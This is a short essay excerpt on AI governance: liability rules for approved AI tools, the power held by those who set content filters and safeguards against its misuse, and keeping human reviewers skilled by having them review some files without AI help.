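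O'Keefe and Frazier mention that a law could treat proper use of an approved tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care. Such a law would prevent victims from suing the company for negligence, which could widen this gap. If the law instead created a presumption that victims could challenge, they could still show that the company should have known better. The overseeing body can also name the person who approved each threshold and record the software version and score for every case. The person who approved a threshold that was bound to miss thousands of items could then be held responsible for that decision, though not for each missed item.

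Whoever sets the filter also has power over people who never learn it exists. Someone can change a few lines of code in software that detects bomb-making instructions and use it to detect protest plans. As a safeguard, Bostrom discusses requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate. For a chatbot screen, the regulator and a court could both have to approve new categories, and an outside auditor could plant harmless political conversations to see whether the screen flags them. These safeguards work only while the bodies remain independent. Nielsen is uneasy about a broader shift of power to the people who design and build technology, and a small team writing the filters for hundreds of millions of users is a good example.

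Officials who leave all routine cases to AI may also lose the skill they need to check its work, and new staff may never acquire that skill. An office can prevent some of this, while only slightly reducing its output, by having officials review some files alone. Suppose an official who works 40 hours a week can review ten files alone or 30 with an AI assistant. Reviewing one file a week alone takes four hours and leaves time for 27 assisted reviews, so the official completes 28 files instead of 30. If the assistant then reviews the same file separately, the office also learns where the official and the assistant disagree.
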